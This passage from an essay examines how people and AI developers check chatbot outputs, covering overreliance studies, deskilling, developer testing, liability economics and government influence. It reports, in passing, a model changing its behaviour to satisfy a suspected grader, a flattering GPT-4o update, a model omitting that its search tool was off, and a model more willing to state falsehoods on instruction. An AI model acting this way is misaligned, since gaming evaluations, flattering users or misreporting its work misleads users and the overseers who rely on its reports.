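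The trial cannot establish Ashoo's further claim that the course made no difference, because everybody took it, but it does show that doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The 14-point gap doesn't isolate harm, because sound advice may have raised the first group's score and no group worked without ChatGPT.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did include people who saw no AI explanation. In the randomised trial, 111 novice medical students made diagnoses with a correct explanation, a misleading one or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. If correct explanations really add nothing for such students, even an AI adviser that is seldom wrong would slightly lower their overall accuracy. But a trial of this size could easily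 have missed a small benefit.

Experience helps users catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The suggestions were only categories on a scale. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people still more trusting, but found no study that had tested this directly.

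*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

In all these experiments, researchers planted errors or selected outputs that contained them, because they needed enough errors to study. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than the 9% that Oumi found in Google's overviews. People might become more alert after several obvious mistakes, or less alert when mistakes are rare, so the detection rates may not apply to ordinary work.

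*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with consultations. The researchers tried to tell notes written by doctors who had PreA's help from those written without it, and did little better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that the doctors checked the text, because a doctor who ignored the chatbot, or who would have reached the same view anyway, would also have written a note like those written without PreA.

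Users also lose useful help when they ignore AI outputs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on written cases by itself, but doctors who could consult it reasoned no better than doctors with the usual resources. Some of them must have overlooked or rejected good answers. Someone who distrusts every output avoids overreliance (accepting wrong outputs) but isn't checking well either.

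### Explanations, links and thinking first

Developers often attach an explanation to an AI's answer so that people can judge whether the answer is right. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations tended to make people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. A wrong answer can come with an explanation as easily as a right one, so the presence of an explanation is little help in telling them apart.

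Links to sources seem to work better than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong answers when the model supplied sources, and also when its explanation contradicted itself. This is one of the clearer cases of checking that works, and it suggests that links are worth including even if most people ignore them. However, the participants had nothing to do but answer the questions, and someone searching on a phone in a pharmacy queue may not check as carefully.

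A third approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think about the problem before they see the AI's answer, or makes the answer slower to get. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asking 199 participants to change the ingredients of a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to decide first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask for it. All three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that wants customers to come back has little reason to offer them. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

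O'Brien and colleagues note that people also rely on AI more when checking takes more time or effort. That alone is unlikely to explain why the junior clinicians missed errors, since their task was to look for them.

### How people check at work

Experiments usually tell participants what to check. At work people decide for themselves, and mostly use whatever method is nearest to hand.

O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 written accounts, collected in the summer of 2025, from researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each account described one task the researcher had used AI for and how they had decided the result was acceptable. In 53% of the accounts, the researcher had run the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which software engineers write to catch mistakes that a person would miss, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true shares may be higher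 because people don't report everything they do, but the ranking is probably right.

A script that runs without crashing may still have dropped a tenth of the patients from a dataset. Scientists often write programs to find a result they don't yet know, so they can't recognise a wrong number by looking at it. The respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than their own ability and experienced ones did the opposite, yet both groups checked in much the same ways.

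Some beginners ask AI only for work they can check. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. In deciding when to use AI, they cared more about whether they could check the result than about deadlines or difficulty. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said, because otherwise she could not tell whether the output was right. This is a sound way to avoid errors, but it gives up help with things they can't do themselves, which is much of what people want from AI. The interviews also rely on the developers' own accounts, and they may be less careful than they say.

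In small businesses, the person who checks an AI output often has to defend it to a client. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people from 21 such businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Producing a draft was rarely the hard part. Most of the effort went into "release work", the paper's term for whatever it takes to make a draft safe to send out. A sales manager clicked the links ChatGPT supplied and got error pages. The answer looked right to the manager, who still had to research it again to find sources to show other people. Others put the same question to three chatbots and compared the replies, which helps only if the chatbots don't all make the same mistake.

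A Kenyan law firm had a better way to check AI output. Its librarian compared legislation with the official gazette and the government printer's texts to see whether Parliament had changed it, and a partner told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes. The check worked because the librarian knew where to look and had the time. A partner in a supplies business, who had no such help, used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where he had little experience. He was pleased with the result but had little basis for judging it.

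These interviews date from the second half of 2023, when the training data for the free version of ChatGPT ended in September 2021, so some of the complaints are out of date. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a later survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, suggests that the extra work has not disappeared. About 85% said they cross-checked AI outputs, typically against one other source, usually Google. Google is a less independent check than it used to be, since the results page may start with another AI answer.

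More than half of the respondents had trouble getting the AI to understand their language, accent or culture, and 43% had trouble with slow answers or weak internet signals. People who reported more kinds of trouble consulted more sources, averaging 1.5 for one kind, 1.6 for two, 2.0 for three and 3.5 for all four, though only six people reported all four. Respondents with connection problems checked slightly less often than others (81% against 87%). The difference could be chance, but it could also be because checking online requires a working connection.

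The survey recruited respondents through social media. Of these, 95% were under 35, and most had been to university. People with less education and older phones may have more to check and fewer ways to check it. A worker in Nairobi and one in New York accept the same terms and the same duty to check, but the Nairobi worker is more likely to get an answer that assumes American rules and have to correct it in his own time. Checking seems to fall most heavily on people the systems serve worst, who have no librarian to do it for them.

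### Responsible for what the machine decides

In the 1980s David Woods, an American researcher who studied how people work with automated systems, described the "responsibility–authority double bind", in which a person is answerable for the outcome of a job but a machine in effect controls how it is done. The person can formally overrule the machine but may lack the information, time or skill to tell when it is wrong. They are answerable whether they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

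Roth, Bennett and Woods saw something like this in 1987 when they studied technicians who used an expert system, an older kind of AI built on hand-written rules, to find faults in electromechanical equipment. Its designers had given the technicians little to do beyond taking readings and entering them. But the instructions were often vague, and the system couldn't handle some situations. In those cases, the technicians needed to understand the equipment well themselves.

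American doctors are in a similar position today. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards declared the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Ashoo points out that the Federation also accepted that doctors may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. A doctor can easily check a cited sentence, but when a recommendation combines several studies, every citation can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. The doctor may then have to read the studies and rebuild the argument, and Ashoo asks what work the AI has saved in that case. The doctor could save time by checking less, but would still be fully responsible.

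People can refuse to use an AI output if they run the business or control their own time. Several of the people in Kenya and Nigeria did refuse for certain tasks. One would never let AI make a financial decision without them, and others would not take statistics from it. Junior employees may not have that choice. Bastos and Ribeiro note that some Brazilian teams already set deadlines on the assumption that developers use AI, so a junior who insists on doing the work by hand will be late. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but a reviewer with 40 files to approve in a morning can have all three and still not be able to check them.

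### Does the skill last?

Checking well requires knowledge and practice, and AI might increase or reduce both. Someone who often sees a good fact-checking system analyze claims might learn how to check claims themselves, or might only learn to rely on the system.

Churina and colleagues tested this with their fact-checking system, Althea, on 961 adults in the United States. One group received Althea's verdict and its evidence. Another explored the evidence with Althea's guidance and formed a judgement step by step. A third group searched for themselves using their usual websites and tools, and a fourth read unrelated news. All four groups then judged whether claims were true, false or impossible to settle. About ten days later, those who came back judged five new claims without Althea.

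| What the group did | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Received Althea's verdict and evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored the evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Churina and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, since the help that makes people most accurate at the time also teaches them the least. Participants didn't retain the corrections well either. Their accuracy on claims they had already judged while seeing Althea's verdict fell from 85% to 58% in ten days.

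The better-supported part of this finding is that Althea did not measurably improve people's scores on new claims. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two Althea groups and the news group, and all three scored almost the same on those claims. Guided exploration, designed to keep users exercising their own judgement, did no better than a finished verdict. The result also means that one session with Althea did no damage, since its users scored about as well as people who had only read the news.

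The success of the people who searched for themselves is less certain. The researchers recruited that group later, so its members were not randomly assigned, and only 46% returned for the follow-up, against 67% to 75% of the others. If the dropouts would have averaged about 48%, the whole group would have scored the same as the news readers. The researchers' worst-case estimate still puts the self-searchers ahead of the Althea groups. But a 16-point lead is large for a short session of doing what people normally do. The self-searchers also worked without Althea both times, while the Althea groups practised with it and were then tested without it. Some participants may have looked things up during the follow-up, which is hard to prevent in an online survey. If they did so out of a habit formed in the first session, that would also be a useful result, though a different one.

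Searching for information themselves doesn't always help people judge claims correctly, either. Churina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which searching online to evaluate false claims could make people believe them more. In their own interviews with eight people, many gave up on unaided fact-checking within five minutes. People may learn more from checking things themselves, but they don't much like doing it. Participants in the main experiment rated the self-search follow-up 3.5 out of 5, while most sessions got about 4.7.

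A smaller experiment by Rani and colleagues, also described by Churina's team, gives more reason for concern. People who discussed news items with a persuasive AI system immediately got better at judging them. Four weeks later, their accuracy without the AI had dropped significantly, mainly in recognising fake items. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished the study.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has, as distinct from a failure to learn it. The best-known field evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations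 done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. One explanation is that they had got used to waiting for the AI to mark suspicious spots.

The study counted adenomas and did not test whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes, though a doctor who sees less unaided will also miss more of what the AI misses. The study also compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the rate before the AI arrived. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the AI would probably have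 made up more of the difference. The loss of skill may therefore be real but account for only part of the six-point drop in unaided detection. The study covered three months and does not show whether the doctors would recover if they regularly worked without the AI.

The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the AI came, whereas junior developers are still acquiring their skills. Bastos and Ribeiro call the juniors' situation a formative paradox, because employers increasingly want juniors who can judge AI output, but using AI cuts short the reading, debugging and failed attempts through which earlier developers learned to judge code. Some of the 13 try to compensate by reviewing everything before they accept it, asking the AI to explain its code, and setting aside time to program without it. It won't be clear whether that is enough until people who have worked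 with AI from their first day have to review the work of others.

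## What can developers check, and what power does that give them?

Each user sees only a few of a model's answers, however carefully they check them. Suppose the woman on warfarin has asked a chatbot ten questions and found every answer right. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right 60% of the time, and one that is right only 80% of the time would still do it 11% of the time, so her ten right answers are weak evidence of which kind she is using. The developer can ask the model 10,000 questions and estimate its accuracy to within a percentage point.

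### From finding an error to fixing it

When a developer tests a model on a large set of questions, the error rate depends on whether the developer counts individual claims or whole responses. Aigazine reports both rates from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025. In those tests, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be right because a response makes several claims. If errors fell at random, a 0.8% error rate per claim would produce the 5.8% rate at seven or eight claims per response. An AI model with web access graded the responses, so the figures also include its mistakes.

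Developers can also draw test questions from the mistakes that all their users report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model in September, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details, gives the conversations to the new model, and records whether it makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. But the test can only contain errors that somebody noticed. If ordinary users catch only about one in six errors, as the junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's medical text did, most errors will never be included.

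Developers can also break part of the system on purpose. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a web search, switched the search tool off, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. A user who received an answer that left this out would have had trouble telling that no search had taken place.

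Because the developer holds the model's parameters, it can look for the internal computations behind a bad answer and retrain the model. Examining those computations can also reveal problems with the tests. According to a reader's summary in a forum discussion of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that its model sometimes changed its behaviour to satisfy a suspected grader. A model that does this may perform better in tests than it does for customers.

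A developer can introduce or repair a fault for all users at once. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, and people in a small trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and users did not have to do anything. Developers do not always make repairs as quickly as they could. Google was still asking the Munich publishers for more information three weeks after their lawyers first wrote.

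### Right once and right every time

Few users ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer changes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, did this systematically in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

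Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). All five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so they were failing at things they could do. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

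These figures don't estimate everyday reliability. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong within four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are also less informative about written questions like the one on ibuprofen. The results do show why a spot check can mislead. Someone who recommends the chatbot to a friend after one good answer doesn't know what it will tell the friend.

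### Answering less, or showing more support

The developer also influences how readily a model answers when it is likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures this with a set of hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those in which the model guessed instead of abstaining, according to the newsletter karozieminski. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 57% of the questions right, the highest score on the test at the time, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. This means that out of every 100 questions, it answered about 37 wrongly and declined about 6. Fable 5 later came first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 50% for Anthropic's Opus 5.

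Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' net scores were about the same. Whether users gained depends on how much a wrong answer would harm them.

A model could state how confident it is in each answer. The developer can test whether those statements are accurate by collecting thousands of answers marked "90% sure" and checking whether about 90% are right. A single user would need years to ask enough questions to run the same test.

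Before showing an answer, a developer can also compare each claim with the cited passages and delete any that lack support. Oumi ran this comparison on Google's AI Overviews after they had appeared, and Google could run a similar one before showing them, but it would lose useful text. By Oumi's counts, a strict filter would delete roughly seven claims from correct overviews for each one it deleted from a wrong overview. Readers would get answers that were shorter and easier to check.

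### Questions a developer cannot settle

A developer can verify that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination, because this is true for nearly every patient. It doesn't know this woman's kidney function, whether she has bled before, or whether her headache followed a fall, which would be a reason to go to hospital. It can train the model to ask her about these things but can't confirm her answers.

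Facts also change after the developer tests for them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in June, so without a search they would miss a guideline revised in August. A search finds newer pages, but it may also find something like the fictional oil company's website that misled the ProPublica reporter. Local facts are even harder to check. A pharmacy's staff know whether it is open on Sunday, but Anthropic has no independent way to find out. Anthropic also acknowledges that the quality of its models' outputs varies by language, so good results in English may be weak evidence of good answers in Swahili.

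For some tasks, nobody has an answer key. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on difficult scientific problems. The teams found that it overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It took specialists to notice this, and specialists often disagree about what is new.

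Informed people disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, or how to weigh a small risk against a large benefit. A developer can check that an answer describes the main positions accurately. Anthropic also tests its models for political bias and even-handedness. But judging even-handedness requires someone to decide which positions deserve consideration and which are mistaken.

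### Who decides what counts as correct

Anyone who counts errors must decide what an error is, and so sets a standard. If a developer then trains its model to meet it, everyone who uses the model gets answers shaped by that standard, usually without knowing what it is.

OpenAI's health scores are a small but unusually well-documented example. HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created, scores answers to health questions against lists of what a good answer should contain. Long answers have more chances to include these things, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before this adjustment, but Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5 after it. OpenAI published both sets of scores and has a reasonable case for the adjustment, since padding makes answers worse. But OpenAI chose which ranking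 to emphasise, and patients who want more explanation might prefer the unadjusted one.

A developer that checks answers against approved references decides which sources count as support, and it may struggle to find references that are independent of AI. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of recently published US news articles. A developer that checks answers against the news will therefore sometimes compare one AI output with another.

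Developers also decide when a model should refuse. Fable 5 has filters for high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and when they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 graduate-level science questions with this fallback switched on. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives a score of 93% with the fallback and 56% if every refusal counts as a failure, so the older model supplied the right answer to about 38% of the questions. Anthropic has serious reasons for the filters, which are meant to stop people from building weapons or breaking into computer systems. But a biology student can also be refused or get the older model's answer, and had no say in what the filters block.

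Scale makes these choices more important. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose a million people ask whether they can combine two medicines. If a thousand pharmacists answer a thousand people each, and each pharmacist has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50,000 people get bad advice. But most pharmacists in the same town know better, so someone may notice the error. If one chatbot with a 5% chance of being wrong answers everybody, the expected number of people misled is the same, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all million are, with fewer people around to contradict the answer. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases because they don't always give the same answer twice, as Kelly and colleagues found.

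Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund. They contend that power over knowledge is concentrating in a few technology companies, and that this threatens democracies as seriously as the concentration of economic power does. They describe a small "epistemic elite" with the information and expertise to shape decisions about AI, while most citizens, researchers and officials cannot judge those decisions well enough to influence them. They want everyone to have rights to information about AI, to the skills to understand it, to participation in decisions and to freedom from manipulation. They don't measure how much power the companies have, but their argument applies well to checking AI outputs, because the company that reports an error rate usually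 also holds the questions, the answers and the model that someone would need to dispute it.

Publishers of encyclopedias and textbooks have always set standards for other people, but critics can read an encyclopedia article and argue about it in public because every reader sees the same text. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, and only its developer can examine the answers as a whole.

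### The company sells what it tests

A developer loses sales if its tests go badly. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra in its launch announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate had fallen to 2% by that evening and later returned to 4.2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and finally became 83%.

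OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how it is run, and that it had made the changes so that users could compare models fairly. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, which makes simple manipulation less likely. But outsiders had little information for judging the results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card does not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. That number affects how precise the result is. A rate of 4.2% on 200 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%, while on 5,000 questions the range would be about 3.7% to 4.8%.

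OpenAI also says it reports the best score at any level of effort, so the ChatGPT that most people use may do worse. Other companies have this problem too. Meta denied in 2025 that it had inflated the scores of its Llama 4 model, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them.

Commercial pressure can affect the model as well as the published figures. A company that trains its model to decline to answer more often will fall behind on the accuracy-only tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Customers may also prefer a worse checker. OpenAI later explained that the flattering version of GPT-4o came partly from giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

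Still, developers do publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. The model complied more often when a system prompt (a deployer's standing instructions to the model) called for a false statement that seemed fairly harmless. That would matter to a pharmacy chain choosing a chatbot. Google released *Humanity's First Exam* even though a competitor's model came first with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Google has made only about a fifth of the questions public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but also prevents outsiders from checking all the questions and answers.

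### Governments can lean on a central checker

A government can more easily influence what people read from chatbots if a few companies do the checking. China does this openly through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, which require providers serving the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. The measures also direct providers to make outputs more accurate and reliable. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set out how to test for compliance. Developers had to keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample. They also needed questions that it should not refuse, to stop it from simply avoiding politics. Developers elsewhere test their models with the same method, but in China the state has a large part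 in deciding which answers pass.

In July 2025, the United States used its power as a customer to set standards for language models. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Few testers would object to the first, "truth-seeking", which means that a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that a model should not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This principle is more contentious because the order's one example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies can still sell different models to the public. But a company that would rather maintain one model may apply the government's standard to all its customers.

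The US government can also cut off access. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, as noted in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, and restored them on 1 July. Export controls govern who may use a technology, so this was not censorship of outputs, but it shows how quickly a government can act through a single company. Users who had tested Fable 5 for their own work and learned where it went wrong lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

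State involvement isn't always a reason for alarm. The Munich court also told Google what its system may not say, but it listed the false statements, gave its reasons in public and left Google free to appeal. Leaving the checks to users wouldn't remove political pressure either, at least in a country that censors the sources they would use.

### The case for letting developers do it

The strongest reply to the argument about power is that somebody has to catch the errors, and developers can often do it with far less work than anyone else. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people a year the same wrong answer about two medicines. If each person spent ten minutes checking, the total would be nearly 17,000 hours, and some would still miss the mistake. A developer that spent even 1,000 hours finding and correcting it would use far less time, and would also protect people who would never have checked.

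A rule that everyone should verify their own answers favours people with time, education and money. When a developer corrects the model, the correction also reaches people without those advantages, although if the developer has tested mainly in English, users who write in other languages may benefit less. Someone worried about unequal power over knowledge therefore has a reason to want developers to check more, even if it gives them more influence.

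Developers also have a self-interested reason to correct errors, because their reputations are at stake. By the time Forlini published her article, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the hallucination rates were already back at their original values. Artificial Analysis and other outside evaluators rank competing models, so a customer who cares about wrong answers can see that Fable 5 came 15th at avoiding them and choose another model.

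Competition works best on errors that customers notice, though, and fluent mistakes are easy to miss. The power argument is also much weaker for some questions than for others. Hardly anyone objects if OpenAI decides that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, because pharmacists everywhere apply the same standard and can correct the company if it is wrong. People have no shared standard for settling questions about the minimum wage, so a developer that trains its model towards one answer is taking a side, however carefully it has checked the facts.

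## How does liability change who checks?

Developers can remove some errors far more cheaply than users can catch them, but they have less reason to spend the money if somebody else pays for the harm. A standard answer in the economics of law is to make whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply pay for it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the cheapest cost avoider. If a developer can prevent a $100 harm by spending $5, and a doctor would have to spend $20 to prevent it, making the developer liable should lead it to spend the $5, even without a rule that requires it to check.

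Developers can make wrong AI answers rarer, and users can catch some of those that remain. A liability rule that gets one of them to do more may let the other do less.

### A doctor who can pay to check

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this trade-off between a developer and a professional user, called the operator. The operator might be a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery. The drug is safe but gains her nothing. Surgery gains her *V*, but it goes badly for a share *q* of patients. When it does, the patient suffers harm *H* and she loses *d* in reputation and regret. She can't tell in advance which patients these will be, so she asks an AI system.

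With probability ρ (rho), the system's information is sound and its advice is right. Otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so a system with a reliability (ρ) of 0.8 is right 90% of the time. De Chiara and his co-authors call any such guess a hallucination, even when it is correct, which is broader than the usual meaning.

Suppose *q* is 0.3 and ρ is 0.8, and take 1,000 patients. Surgery would help 700 of them and harm 300. The AI has sound information on 800 patients and recommends surgery for 560 of those, always rightly. It guesses about the other 200, and recommends surgery for 70 whom it would help and 30 whom it would harm. The doctor therefore sees 660 recommendations to operate, of which 630 are right, and after any one of them she should be 95.5% sure that surgery will go well. In symbols, her belief is

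(1 + ρ)(1 − *q*) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − *q*) + (1 − ρ)*q*].

This follows from Bayes' rule. The AI recommends surgery with probability (1 + ρ)/2 if the surgery would go well and (1 − ρ)/2 if it would go badly, and the factors of 1/2 cancel.

Before acting, the doctor can pay *k* to investigate the advice. In the model, a check exposes a hallucination with some probability *m* below 1, but to simplify the arithmetic, suppose it always does. Let *V* be 10, *H* 100 and *d* 2, and suppose first that the doctor pays for any harm. When a check exposes a hallucination, she knows only that surgery harms 30% of patients, which is far too many, so she prescribes the drug. Checking all 660 recommendations would stop 30 harmful operations, saving her 92 on each (a loss of 102 less a gain of 10). It would also stop 70 operations that would have gone well, at a cost of 10 each. The net saving, before subtracting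 *k*, is 2,760 − 700 = 2,060, or about 3.1 per recommendation.

If the developer pays for the harm, the doctor loses only 2 from a bad operation and still has a net gain of 8, so she gains nothing by checking.

The same reasoning covers rules that split the loss. If the doctor pays a share γ (gamma) of the harm, and would follow the advice if she didn't check it, a check is worth

*m*(1 − ρ)[*q*(γ*H* + *d*) − *V*] / [(1 + ρ)(1 − *q*) + (1 − ρ)*q*].

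| Share of the harm the doctor pays | Value of a perfect check, ρ = 0.8 | Value of a perfect check, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

Halving her share of the loss cuts the value of checking by almost three-quarters, because her losses from operations that a check wrongly stops stay the same. If a check costs 2 and reliability is 0.8, she will check only if she bears at least about 75% of the harm, so an equal split would produce no checking.

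She also stops checking once the AI is reliable enough. With full liability and a checking cost of 2, she checks at a reliability of 0.8 but not at 0.95, and the switch comes at about 0.87. The number of patients harmed then rises from none to between seven and eight per thousand. In the model, this is still the right decision because about 122 more patients have successful operations and she avoids the cost of checking, although the patients who are harmed might disagree.

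This argument depends on the doctor being good at checking. The junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's medical text caught 15.8% of its hallucinations. At that rate, with a reliability of 0.8, a check is worth only about 0.5 to a fully liable doctor, so she wouldn't do it if it costs 2. Making her liable would determine who compensates the patient, but it wouldn't get anyone to check the advice.

### What developers do when they pay, and when they don't

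De Chiara and colleagues also model how each liability rule affects the developer. Customers in the model know roughly how good current AI is, but they can't see how much a particular developer has spent on improving its own system, so they won't pay extra for the improvement. If the doctor is liable, the developer gains nothing by investing and doesn't invest.

A liable developer does gain from making its system more reliable. If doctors follow the system's advice unchecked, the developer expects to pay *q*(1 − ρ)*H*/2 per patient, so in the example each percentage point of reliability saves it 0.15 per patient. It will keep improving the system until the next point costs more than that. If doctors check the advice, they catch some of the errors, so the saving is multiplied by 1 − *m*. If they caught every error, the developer would save nothing by improving the system and would have no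 reason to do so.

The choice between the two rules is therefore between better checking and better AI. According to the paper's Proposition 2, making the expert liable can be the better rule only if checking is cheap and effective enough to be worthwhile, and only at intermediate levels of reliability, where a liable expert would check. If the AI is less reliable than that, nobody should use it for risky decisions. If it is more reliable, experts stop checking whoever is liable, so expert liability achieves nothing, while developer liability still encourages the developer to improve the AI. "Better" here means higher combined profits for the developer and the expert, which equal social welfare if victims receive full compensation.

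The best rule switches from expert to developer liability before experts would stop checking. With the paper's illustrative values, its formulas put the switch at a reliability of about 0.65, although a liable expert would keep checking up to about 0.89. Between those points, her checks still catch errors, but the improvements a liable developer would make are worth more. This is an argument for shifting liability towards developers as AI improves, and for doing so field by field, because reliability, harm and the cost of checking all vary.

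Proposition 3 describes apparent improvements that backfire. If experts become better at catching errors, a liable developer may choose a less accurate system and leave more of the checking to them. If experts care more about their reputations, they may follow the AI only above a certain accuracy, and a developer that can't convince them the AI has reached that level may give up on improving it. Better underlying technology can reduce combined profits, because experts stop checking and the developer then has to pay for every error they would have caught.

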